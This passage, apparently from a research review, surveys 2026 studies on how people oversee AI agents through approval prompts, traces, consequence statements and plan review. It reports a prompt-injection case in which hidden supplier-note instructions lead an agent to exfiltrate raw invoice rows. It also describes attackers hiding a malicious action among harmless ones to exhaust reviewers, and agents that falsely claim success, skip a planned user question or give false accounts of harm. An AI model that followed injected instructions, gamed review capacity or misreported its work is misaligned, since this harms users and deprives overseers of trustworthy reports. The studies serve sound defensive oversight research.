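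The experiment compared a few checks with a single check, not with a prompt before every action, so it doesn't show that people would catch more harm if a coding agent asked less often. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained a mistake, which gave them good reason to stay alert. The model also assumes that people notice a mistake when asked to check, whereas most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. Most importantly, the model is designed to save time and assumes that the agent can redo any wrong step, but redoing a step would not bring back the customer records. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

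### Attention as a limited budget

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when the checks themselves wear people out. In this simulation, a "guard" scores each action for risk, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the others to a person. That person is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews and then gets worse. The chance of judging review number n correctly is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

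Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is right every time up to the 25th review, half the time at the 50th, and 20% of the time from the 65th onward. The guard lets dangerous actions through if it sends the reviewer too few, but if it sends too many, the reviewer is exhausted by the time the dangerous ones arrive.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
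|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Attackers can exploit the same mechanism. When the capacity is 25 and the guard sends 88% of routine actions for review, an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones succeeds 40% of the time.

No people took part, and Turan says that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Only a human experiment could show where the best share lies, or whether the curve has this shape. Anthropic's test suggests that the curve overestimates how well people review. Its testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is worse than Turan's reviewer does when most exhausted. If reviewers miss most dangerous commands even early in a session, saving their attention for the important prompts would not be enough.

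### The case that agents degrade oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" in ways that go beyond approving actions out of fatigue. Good oversight requires attention, awareness of the situation and skill at the underlying task, and people lose all three when an automated system does the work. They are then least able to step in during the rare emergencies that require it. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

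They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user's click counts as a success. Training may then favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which weaken scrutiny further. Similarly, an agent that forecasts its own possible actions, and is trained to win approval, could learn to leave out the alarming ones.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies including breaks, regular practice without AI, and having users record their own judgement before they see the agent's. They would also plant known errors to find out whether people are still checking, much as Anthropic did. They argue that better explanations and logs would not solve the problem, because people need the same weakened attention to use them, and an explanation can itself be wrong.

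The argument is plausible, but much of its evidence on lost skills comes from other kinds of automation and from chatbots. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within a session, and a night's sleep might reverse it. Experience can also change how people supervise without making them worse at it. In usage records that Wu and colleagues cite, experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

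There is better evidence that people defer to agents without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 analysts worked with a coding agent randomly set to favour one of two defensible methods at each decision. The analysts chose the agent's method 86% of the time, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer when justifying their choices. The trial shows how strongly an agent can steer people, but because both methods were defensible, it doesn't show that the analysts' judgement got worse.

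### What a range of next actions would inherit

Most of Anthropic's testers approved the command even though the danger was visible and they had time to act, because the agent was waiting for their answer. A forecast is supposed to provide the same two things, but it doesn't help supervisors who don't read it. A list of four possible actions takes longer to read than one command, so adding such a list to every prompt could make approval fatigue worse.

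In the earlier example, following the forecast reduced the average loss per action from 5 to 1.27. If supervisors acted on only 13.6% of the forecast's flags, the loss would be about 4.5, so most of the benefit would disappear.

That may be too pessimistic, because a forecast can also be used to decide when to interrupt the supervisor. In the example, it flags only 13.5% of actions, so a supervisor would get about one prompt for every seven they get now. About 30% of the flagged actions are harmful, compared with 5% of all actions. People might read these prompts more carefully, but neither Zhou's experiment nor Turan's simulation tested this. Researchers could test it by repeating Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous option planted in the range, provided they also count how many sound actions people refuse.

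## Stating what an action will cause, compared with listing what the agent did

The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, so an attentive tester could have refused them on sight. Other actions look harmless unless the supervisor knows what the agent did several steps earlier. A designer can show those steps in a trace and let the supervisor infer what they mean, or have the system infer and state what the pending action will cause.

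### What people miss in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The agent produces a trace containing its planned steps, actions, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

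In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks to run at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

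The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text described the answer and the process, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership did not want guest passes. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification, though the specification took them longest. Each summary came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

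Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The same could happen in the cleanup example, where every step before the deletion is sensible.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full trace, with a green tick beside each requirement the agent had met and links to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong. When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the original trace. The difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation after a correction for small samples (Hedges' g = -0.65, 95% interval -1.54 to 0.12). The interval includes zero, so the gain in speed could be chance.

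Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1% (g = 0.18). Judging by the published figures, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and the entire rise came from accepting all 24 right answers with the new display instead of 22. Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new display, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6 (g = 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88).

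The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers placed them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, it got a tick. A summary like this repeats the agent's mistakes and makes them look like verified results.

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, studied 96 runs by web agents and found that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. Their tool picks out the web pages behind the answer and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place. In a test with 14 people, those who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average with the tool and 168 without it. When the agent was wrong, people corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 without it. The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

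Better traces therefore seem to save time more reliably than they help people catch errors. But the participants in these studies checked answers after the agent had finished, and had no harmful action to stop. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) describes a planned experiment that would come closer to testing whether people stop harmful actions. Reviewers would see an agent's code changes alone, with the raw trace, or with evidence extracted from the trace, and the experiment would mainly measure how often they approve incorrect changes.

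### A permitted file with forbidden contents

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed an approval prompt for cases where the danger lies in the agent's earlier steps. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains hidden instructions from an attacker, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

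The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but the file's contents break the user's rule. Someone who reads the request carefully could still approve it, and the checks people commonly make would not help much. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of practitioners said they check the file named in a permission request, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title.

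The system that Hossain and colleagues built, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, keeps track of where each file's contents came from. Write L(z) for the set of sources behind a file z. When the agent reads files z₁ to zₖ and then writes a new file z′, the new file inherits all their sources:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

If the agent reads the invoices and writes report.csv, the invoices become a source of report.csv. If it then copies report.csv to totals.csv, the invoices become a source of totals.csv too, regardless of the file's name. The rule is conservative, because a new file inherits a source even if the agent copied nothing from that source.

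The system records each operation and links files as "derived from" or "copied to" one another, then checks how the agent produced the outgoing file against the user's restriction. Checking only whether the file came from the raw rows would flag too much, since a legitimate file of totals also comes from them.

Before a consequential action, a monitor uses this record to predict the result. Here, it predicts that the auditor will receive a file containing raw invoice rows. It then returns a verdict of allowed, violation, or, if the record is incomplete, unknown. The record comes from the agent's actual operations, not from its description of them, which is a sensible precaution. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that in 68% of the harmful cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account of events.

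The approval prompt shows the user's restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. Directly above the buttons is a statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The prompt highlights the earlier events behind this statement so that the user can check them. It doesn't show the monitor's verdict, so the user still has to decide whether the consequence is acceptable.

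### Four prompts for the same requests

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger against three other prompts with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one of the four prompts and made 12 decisions, six about unsafe requests and six about sound ones, for 960 decisions in total. The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done, in order. The fourth, the ledger, organised the same facts as the third around the consequence.

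| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | d' | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33.2 s |

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The log can be credited with only part of this effect, because the third prompt added the user's restriction along with it. That restriction, "summary totals only", might have helped even without the log.

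The comparison between the log and the ledger matters most here because it holds the facts constant. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger probably helped, but the experiment was too small to rule out no effect or slight harm. Approvals of sound requests fell by an estimated 1.7 points, which is even less certain. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and call it exploratory.

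The time saving is somewhat better established. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger, and the interval for this difference just excludes zero. They also answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly with the ledger and 76.7% with the log, though this difference could also be chance. They rated their workload about the same with the ledger and the log, and much higher with either than with the short description.

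Unlike the specification in the trace study, the ledger did not seem to make people overconfident. The Brier score of their stated confidence, where lower is better, was 0.143 with the ledger and 0.164 with the log. This score also improves when people make more correct decisions, so the lower score is only indirect evidence that their confidence became better calibrated.

### Better judgement or more caution

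People refused more unsafe requests as the prompts became fuller, but they also refused more sound ones. The values of d' in the table, calculated from the published counts, help separate better judgement from greater caution. With the short description, people stopped 45.0% of unsafe requests and 8.3% of sound ones:

d' = z(45.0%) − z(8.3%) = −0.126 + 1.383 = 1.257

With the ledger, they stopped 75.8% and 14.2%:

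d' = z(75.8%) − z(14.2%) = 0.701 + 1.073 = 1.774

People therefore became both more cautious and better at telling unsafe requests from sound ones. If they had only become more cautious, and refused the same 14.2% of sound requests, they would have stopped about 57% of unsafe ones. They stopped 76%, so better judgement accounts for more than half of the improvement.

The same calculation for the log and the ledger suggests that caution explains about a third of the difference in unsafe approvals. However, d' rises by only 0.17 between them, with a standard error of about 0.27. Even the full rise from the short description to the ledger, 0.52 with a standard error of about 0.28, is just short of conventional significance. These standard errors treat all decisions as independent, although each person made 12, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

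The differences could still matter in practice. Using this experiment's error rates, and the losses and share of harmful actions from the cleanup example, the average loss per action would be 2.95 with the short description and 2.41 with the exact action. Both are worse than stopping every action, which causes a loss of 2. The loss would be 1.93 with the log and 1.55 with the ledger, not counting the extra reading time. But half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people who rarely see unsafe requests will probably approve a larger share of them.

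### Dependencies across several steps

The ledger should help most when a violation depends on a long history. In workflows with 12 steps, people approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the violation depended on a dependency running through several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each prompt.

Suppose the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a spreadsheet, turns the spreadsheet into an appendix, and attaches the appendix to a report. A sentence saying only that the report contains invoice rows leaves out these steps, so a reader may find it hard to believe or check. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the chain as a small diagram or step by step. This might help, but the log also listed every step, and people did no better with it.

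People with the log approved 23% of these cases, compared with 32.5% of unsafe requests overall, so these cases were not especially hard for them. The ledger also seemed to help with violations visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient. Approvals of those fell from 10 of 40 with the log to 7 of 40 with the ledger. That is at least as large a proportional drop as for violations that depended on earlier steps, where approvals fell from 29 of 80 to 22 of 80. If this is not chance, some of the ledger's benefit must come from something other than connecting past events, perhaps a clearer layout. All these groups are small, and some overlap.

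### When the monitor misses something

Participants saw only correct consequence statements, but a working system has to produce the statements itself. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately on 120 violations and 120 matching harmless actions. It detected 107 of the violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms. Its d' was about 2.97, compared with 1.77 for the people using the ledger, although the two tests used different cases.

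The monitor also worked well without a human reviewer. Hossain and colleagues had it block violations and unknown cases for two small language-model agents under attack. One agent carried out an unsafe action in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and the other in 7, down from 58. With the monitor, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

These results depend on a complete record. With the full record, the monitor detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps. It detected 60% without the links between files and 64% with parts of the record missing. In the latter case, blocking every unknown action also cut one agent's completion rate on harmless runs to 77%. A real office has many programs that would not report to such a monitor. If an employee pastes invoice rows into a shared document by hand, the monitor may have no record of where they came from.

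A missed link could also show the user a reassuring but incomplete statement. Hossain and colleagues recognise this danger and propose an experiment in which some of the statements are wrong. Until someone runs it, nobody knows whether people would check the highlighted events or just believe the sentence above the buttons, though the results with green ticks are not encouraging.

They also suggest that the monitor could block clear violations itself and send only the unknown cases to a person. This would greatly reduce the number of prompts. But in the unknown cases the monitor lacks the evidence to state the full consequence, so people would have to decide without the ledger's main advantage.

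### Running the action before approving it

A system can sometimes run an action somewhere safe and observe its effects instead of predicting them. Caper, the mechanism in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), runs each shell command in an isolated copy of the environment. An approver then compares the observed effects with the task, and the system undoes the command if the approver blocks it. This can reveal harm hidden in a setup script before the user approves the script.

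The effects can still change between the approval and the action. For example, a user might approve deleting everything in a folder that holds two temporary files, and a colleague might add a contract to it before the agent acts. EffectGuard, from *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, asks the user to approve the specific effects of a trial run, then checks just before the real run that the action will not go beyond them. In a test on 1,377 actions proposed by language models, approving the tool, the session or the command's details led to unsafe effects beyond what the user had approved in 7.8% of cases, while EffectGuard allowed none. The test doesn't show whether users would judge the effects well.

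YoloFS, the file system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, lets the agent work normally but holds back its changes until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the agent saw the changes as consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them. Holding back changes can't undo a leak, so YoloFS asks for permission before the agent reads sensitive files.

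People seem to like seeing effects in advance. *Semantic Commit* (2025) tested a tool that helps people update the instructions an AI system remembers. Participants in the user study preferred to see which existing instructions a change would conflict with before making edits. As with the naval displays, this preference doesn't show that seeing effects in advance improves decisions.

For the backup folder, a trial run would list every file the deletion would remove, and delaying the deletion would leave time to restore them. But neither would show that no other copies exist.

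### One chosen action, not several possible ones

The ledger experiment modestly supports stating what an action will cause. It is unusually relevant to the choice between a trace and a forecast because both groups had the same facts. But people with the ledger also saw the agent's history, so the experiment compared a log with a log organised around a forecast. It can't show whether the forecast would work without the history.

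The ledger also forecasts only the effect of an action the agent has already chosen. The record almost completely determines that effect. If report.csv contains raw rows and the agent sends it, the auditor will get raw rows. The agent's next choice is much less certain, so a list of possible actions would sometimes be wrong even with a perfect record. People who did well with correct statements about one action might do worse when they have to judge four possible actions from uncertain statements.

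Such a list could appear earlier, however. When the agent read the supplier's note, a forecast might have shown that the agent was likely to copy the raw rows and send them out. The user could then have stopped it before it copied anything. But copying the rows was harmless as long as the file stayed inside the company, and an agent that handles invoices may copy rows for many legitimate reasons. Warnings at that stage would probably be false alarms more often than warnings just before the file goes out.

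A list could also be useful after a refusal. If the user refuses to let the agent send report.csv, the agent may still be following the attacker's instructions and could paste the rows into the body of an email instead. The consequence statement for report.csv contains no warning of this.

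## Showing the whole plan before the agent starts

Suppose the agent in the invoice example had first shown the user a plan to read the invoices, add up the totals, write a report and send it to the auditor. The user would have rightly approved it. Even an honest agent could not have included copying the raw rows in the plan, because the attacker's instructions were in a supplier's note that it had not yet read. A plan covers more of the agent's future actions than an approval prompt does, but the agent writes it when it knows least about the task.

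In plan review, the agent lists the steps it intends to take, and the person edits, approves or rejects the list. People often object at this stage; for example, they reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. After the review, the agent turns the steps into actions.

### How a run departs from its plan

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can misunderstand the goal when it writes the plan, and it can go wrong again when it carries the plan out.

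He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, give an example of the second kind of failure. A user wants a week in Japan that includes seven sights, with the deer park in Nara on 4 October, and hotels that cost no more than 10,000 yen a night. The agent's plan has three main steps:

1. Collect the requirements and draw up possible itineraries.
2. Show the itineraries to the user and ask them to choose one.
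3. Book hotels within the budget.

The researchers rated this plan as correct. But when the agent carried it out alone, it chose route 1 without asking anyone and booked hotels to match. The right choice was route 2. Only 6% of the unsupervised runs ended correctly.

The user could not have seen this mistake in the plan, because the plan explicitly included the question that the agent skipped, and the two routes did not exist until the agent had finished the first step. Most plans leave choices like this open. If four steps each leave the agent three options, the same plan allows 81 different runs. The system could show the user the range of next actions at each of these points, but only once it has identified them.

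Small departures from the plan also add up. If an agent follows each step as written 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will follow an entire ten-step plan only about 60% of the time. Some departures are unavoidable because the software changes while the agent is using it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions windows that change while the agent works and permission requests that appear after it has made its plan.

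### Plans that look right

He and colleagues tested whether people can find and fix bad plans. They recruited 347 people online and analysed results from the 248 who remained after attention checks and other exclusions. Each participant supervised an agent through six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or change each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. People who could edit the plan could add, delete, split or rewrite steps. Those who could control each action could let the agent proceed, give it feedback, or specify a different action.

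The three riskier tasks had flawed plans, and the three less risky ones had correct plans. The "trusted the plan" column covers the group that could do neither. The other percentages are the share of runs that ended with a correct result.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct: no involvement | Correct: edited plan | Correct: approved actions | Correct: did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
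| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

People trusted nearly every plan. In the two groups that could not edit plans, they distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the correct ones. If distrusting a flawed plan counts as a hit, d', which measures how well they told flawed plans from correct ones, was about 0. He and colleagues attribute this to how plausible the plans were, since the plans were clearly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for.

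However, the researchers' ratings are an imperfect standard. The researchers asked people whether carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome. They counted trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, although that plan led to the right result 78% of the time, and counted trust in the trip plan as correct, although that plan almost always led to the wrong result. People still do badly when judged against actual results, because their trust stayed between 79% and 94% while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%.

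The currency task shows how hard a flaw in a plan can be to spot. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan included both transactions, with the right amounts, but put them under one main step. The agent turned each main step into a single action, so it made the first transaction and skipped the second. People could find the flaw only by remembering that rule from the tutorial and applying it to a plan that otherwise looked correct.

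A plan may contain more information than people get out of it. *CURA* (2026) describes an automated monitor for agents that operate a computer. Before the agent's first action, evidence from the planning stage predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.74, meaning that about 74% of the time, a task that later failed got a higher risk score than one that succeeded. Under the usual assumptions, this corresponds to a d' of about 0.9. The tasks were different from those of He and colleagues, so the two results don't directly compare people with machines, but they suggest that a screen could mark which plans deserve a second look.

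### Many edits, few improvements

In this experiment, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could approve actions changed at least one of the agent's choices. Yet the average success rate was 54% with neither kind of involvement and 56% with both, and the groups' averages did not differ statistically significantly.

Editing raised the currency plan's average rating from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale, but it made all three correct plans worse. In the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% when people edited the plan and the agent then ran it unsupervised. Making a correct plan worse is the planning equivalent of stopping a sound action, and a study that counted only repaired plans would not have shown this harm.

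Approving actions helped most with the trip, where success rose from 6% to 23%. The agent had already drawn up the routes by the time people reviewed its choice, so they could compare that choice with the user's request. Most runs still ended with a wrong result.

Approving actions was useless in the currency task. The agent never proposed the second transaction, so no approval prompt appeared for it, and people who noticed the omission at this stage could not go back and add a step. An approval prompt can reveal a harmful action, but only someone who can see the whole sequence can notice a missing one. A plan shows that sequence, so a supervisor could notice, for example, that an agent is going to delete a folder without first making a backup.

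Plans are less useful for catching errors of detail. He and colleagues found that 235 of 717 runs with a correct plan had gone wrong. In 48.9% of these failures the agent chose the right type of action but got a detail wrong, such as the route. In 48.5% it failed to produce a valid action, and in only 2.6% did it choose the wrong type. A display of possible next actions would therefore have to include their details, because one that listed only types, such as "select itinerary" or "book hotel", would also have missed nearly all of these failures.

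People who took part in both planning and execution reported a higher mental load. Those who edited plans were less confident in the plans, and those who approved actions were less confident in the results. Involvement did not improve the match between trust and quality, as it might have if confidence had fallen mainly in the bad plans. One participant found planning hard and "mostly left the default plans" because they looked fine.

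The experiment has several weaknesses. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, and the far more capable models of 2026 probably make fewer of these mistakes. Every risky task had a flawed plan and every less risky task a correct one, so the results don't show whether people would have read the plans differently if the stakes had been equal. Participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, which is a weak substitute for risking their own money. The researchers also excluded four people as outliers for producing more than three low-quality plans, which may make editing look slightly better than it was.

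He and colleagues suggest showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step of the plan. In the currency task, this would have shown one transaction beside a step that described two, and many people might have noticed the mismatch. It would have helped less with the trip, because the system could not have shown "select route 1" before any routes existed. For such cases, they propose letting the agent complete a trial run first, so that people can see the simulated result before deciding whether to step in.

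### Fewer problems, but not much better interventions

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants supervise agents in a live web environment, a less tidy setting than simulated trip booking. They compared four oversight strategies that differed in how the person and agent divided the work and in how closely the person was involved.

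Agents took problematic actions less often with the plan-based strategies. But once such an action became visible, these strategies did not improve people's success at correcting it as much. No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and trust showed the clearest context-dependent differences between strategies.

This is probably the most relevant evidence on plans, because it separates two easily confused benefits. A plan can prevent a bad action from coming up, or it can prepare the supervisor to stop one. The results support prevention more strongly. Participants' accounts suggest that whether they intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgement, and a plan approved ten minutes earlier does not alert them when such a moment arrives.

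The lower rate of problems also doesn't prove that reading plans helped, because an agent that has to write a plan may behave better even if nobody reads it. To separate the two effects, researchers could have every agent write a plan but show it to only half of the supervisors.

### Why intervention rates can mislead

Rates of successful intervention are hard to compare across strategies, because a strategy also changes which problems are left for people to catch.

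Suppose that in 100 tasks without plan review, agents attempt 30 obviously harmful actions and 10 subtly harmful ones. Supervisors stop 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Now suppose plan review prevents 20 of the obvious actions and none of the subtle ones, while the supervisors' skill stays the same.

| | Without plan review | With plan review |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious harmful actions attempted | 30 | 10 |
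| Subtle harmful actions attempted | 10 | 10 |
| Stopped by the supervisor | 24 + 2 = 26 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| Share stopped | 65% | 50% |
| Harmful actions that go through | 14 | 10 |

With plan review, supervisors are just as good as before and fewer harmful actions go through, but supervisors seem worse because the share stopped falls from 65% to 50%. If planning mostly removed the subtle problems, the bias would run the other way, and the share stopped would rise even though nobody had become more alert. Having fewer problems also makes the share less certain.

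The weaker gains in intervention that Chen, Zhang and colleagues found do not show that plans leave supervisors unprepared, because the remaining problems may have been harder to recognise. The analysis by He and colleagues has a related weakness. To isolate the effect of approving actions, they left out tasks in which a participant had made the plan worse. This removed cases only from the groups that could edit plans, and it raised the average success rate of the group that could both edit plans and approve actions from 56% to 58%.

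Researchers can avoid this problem in two ways. They can count the harmful actions that go through per task started, which in the example correctly favours plan review (10 instead of 14). Or they can insert the same harmful action at the same point for everyone, whatever the plan was, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. The count per task is more useful for deciding whether a company should adopt plan review, while the inserted action is a cleaner test of whether reading a plan makes supervisors more alert.

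### How developers use plans

Outside experiments, people can also decide how much to check after they approve a plan. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Most of the developers used coding agents daily or several times a week.

The developers put a lot of work into planning. They drafted and revised plans with the agent, questioned its design choices, broke large tasks into small ones and sometimes wrote the crucial code themselves. One learned not to leave an agent alone on a long project because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Several found that planning saved them from reviewing and repairing code afterwards.

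Developers found it hard to know how detailed a plan should be. One compared the problem to asking an agent for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent plans the stop but leaves out how long it should last. People fill in such gaps without noticing, which makes them hard to spot when reading the plan.

Developers rarely watched the agent once it was running. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was mainly because the tasks were small and finished quickly. When developers did spot a problem during a run, they often failed to correct the agent. One said that giving it the right context didn't get it back on track, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. This would make planning more important, because intervening later is less likely to work.

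After the agent finished, some developers treated the plan as a faithful record of what it had done. Dhanorkar and colleagues saw this in five interviews. One developer looked at the plan and the final output and didn't care "what it does in between". This saves a lot of reading, but a supervisor who checked the trip to Japan this way would wrongly conclude that the agent had asked the user to choose a route.

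Supervisors can't rely on the agent's final report to reveal failures. *CURA* recorded 71 failures on 361 computer tasks, and in 64 of them the agent ended by claiming success. The agent acknowledged that something had blocked it in only three of those 64 reports. There was no sign of deliberate deception, but a developer who compared these reports with the plan would have found no discrepancy.

Plan review may therefore replace later checks instead of adding to them. That would fit both the web experiment, in which plans reduced the number of problems more reliably than they improved people's responses, and the interviews by Salerno and colleagues, whose participants tended to step back as they became more confident in the agent. If reading a good plan produces that confidence, a supervisor could be less prepared when the agent departs from it than someone who had seen no plan.

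Interviews can't establish how common this is. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and had generous budgets for using agents. People who give agents longer tasks might watch them more closely.

### Planned steps in a car

Feedback about planned steps can also make people trust an agent more without making it more reliable. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested a voice assistant with 45 participants in a car mock-up. In a typical task, the assistant had to find a contact's address, check the battery and add a charging stop to the route. In four of the eight tasks, it was silent until it had finished, while in the others it announced its planned steps and intermediate results in speech and on a screen. Participants either sat in the stationary car or used mouse clicks to keep a simulated one in its lane.

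People preferred the updates. The assistant seemed much faster to them (an effect of 1.01 standard deviations), they rated the experience more highly (0.54), and they trusted the assistant more (0.38). They also reported a slightly lower task load (-0.26), even though they had more to listen to.

The experiment didn't measure intervention. The assistant followed a fixed script, participants read their requests aloud from the screen, and the researchers told them that the study was not about the AI's performance. The extra trust therefore came from the presentation. It could help or harm a supervisor, depending on how often a real assistant is wrong. The updates also combined planned steps with results, so the experiment doesn't show which of them participants liked.

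In interviews afterwards, participants wanted detailed updates at first and fewer as the assistant proved reliable, but they wanted the detail back for new, ambiguous or high-stakes requests. This is sensible and would reduce the reading that makes people tired of approval prompts. But the system would have to recognise a high-stakes request. An agent that mistakes the backup folder for junk would treat deleting it as routine and give no detailed update.

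### What current interfaces display

The interfaces in use differ widely in what they show. Magentic-UI, the research system whose traces people struggled to check, lets users edit the plan beforehand, take over the browser and approve consequential actions, according to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Kirmayr and colleagues describe three commercial products. Cursor, a coding tool, works almost silently and gives details on demand, the general-purpose agent Manus narrates each step, and the search assistant Perplexity previews its steps but withholds intermediate results. (Such products change quickly, and these descriptions are from early 2026 at the latest.)

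Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents, can email a person when an agent needs a decision. According to Microsoft's documentation, the email includes details of the agent, the tool and the conversation, with a link to an "activity map" where the person can find the action in question.

Atlas (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a workspace for researchers who leave agents running for hours or days, comes closest to displaying the agent's choices as a set of branches. It centers on a tree that shows which directions the agent pursued, deferred and ruled out, and why. In the paper's example, an agent investigates why a prompting method works on some tests and fails on others. Overnight it runs 46 experiments, but it also narrows six families of models to two and adopts a scoring rule that throws out partially correct answers. Either decision could change the conclusion, and a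 plan to "run experiments across several models" would not have shown either one.

The table compares these interfaces with Claude Code and Graph of Trace, a research system that Suh and colleagues describe. A dash means the descriptions mention no such display.

| Interface | Plan | Pending action | Trace | Discarded options | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | Yes, editable | For consequential actions | Yes | – | – |
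| Claude Code | Yes, for approval | In Manual mode | Yes | – | – |
| Copilot Studio | – | In review requests | Activity map | – | – |
| Cursor | – | – | On demand | – | – |
| Manus | – | – | Narrated step by step | – | – |
| Perplexity | Preview of steps | – | – | – | – |
| Graph of Trace | – | – | Graph, during the run | – | – |
| Atlas | – | – | Tree and transcript, after the run | Yes, with reasons | – |

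When these tools look ahead, they show a single plan or a single pending action. None shows a range of actions the agent might take next or attaches probabilities to its options. Researchers have built displays of several alternative plans, but these are a different kind of tool. The directions that Atlas marks as deferred are a partial exception, since a researcher could send the agent back to pursue one of them. But they are options for the person to choose from, with no estimate of what the agent would do if left alone.

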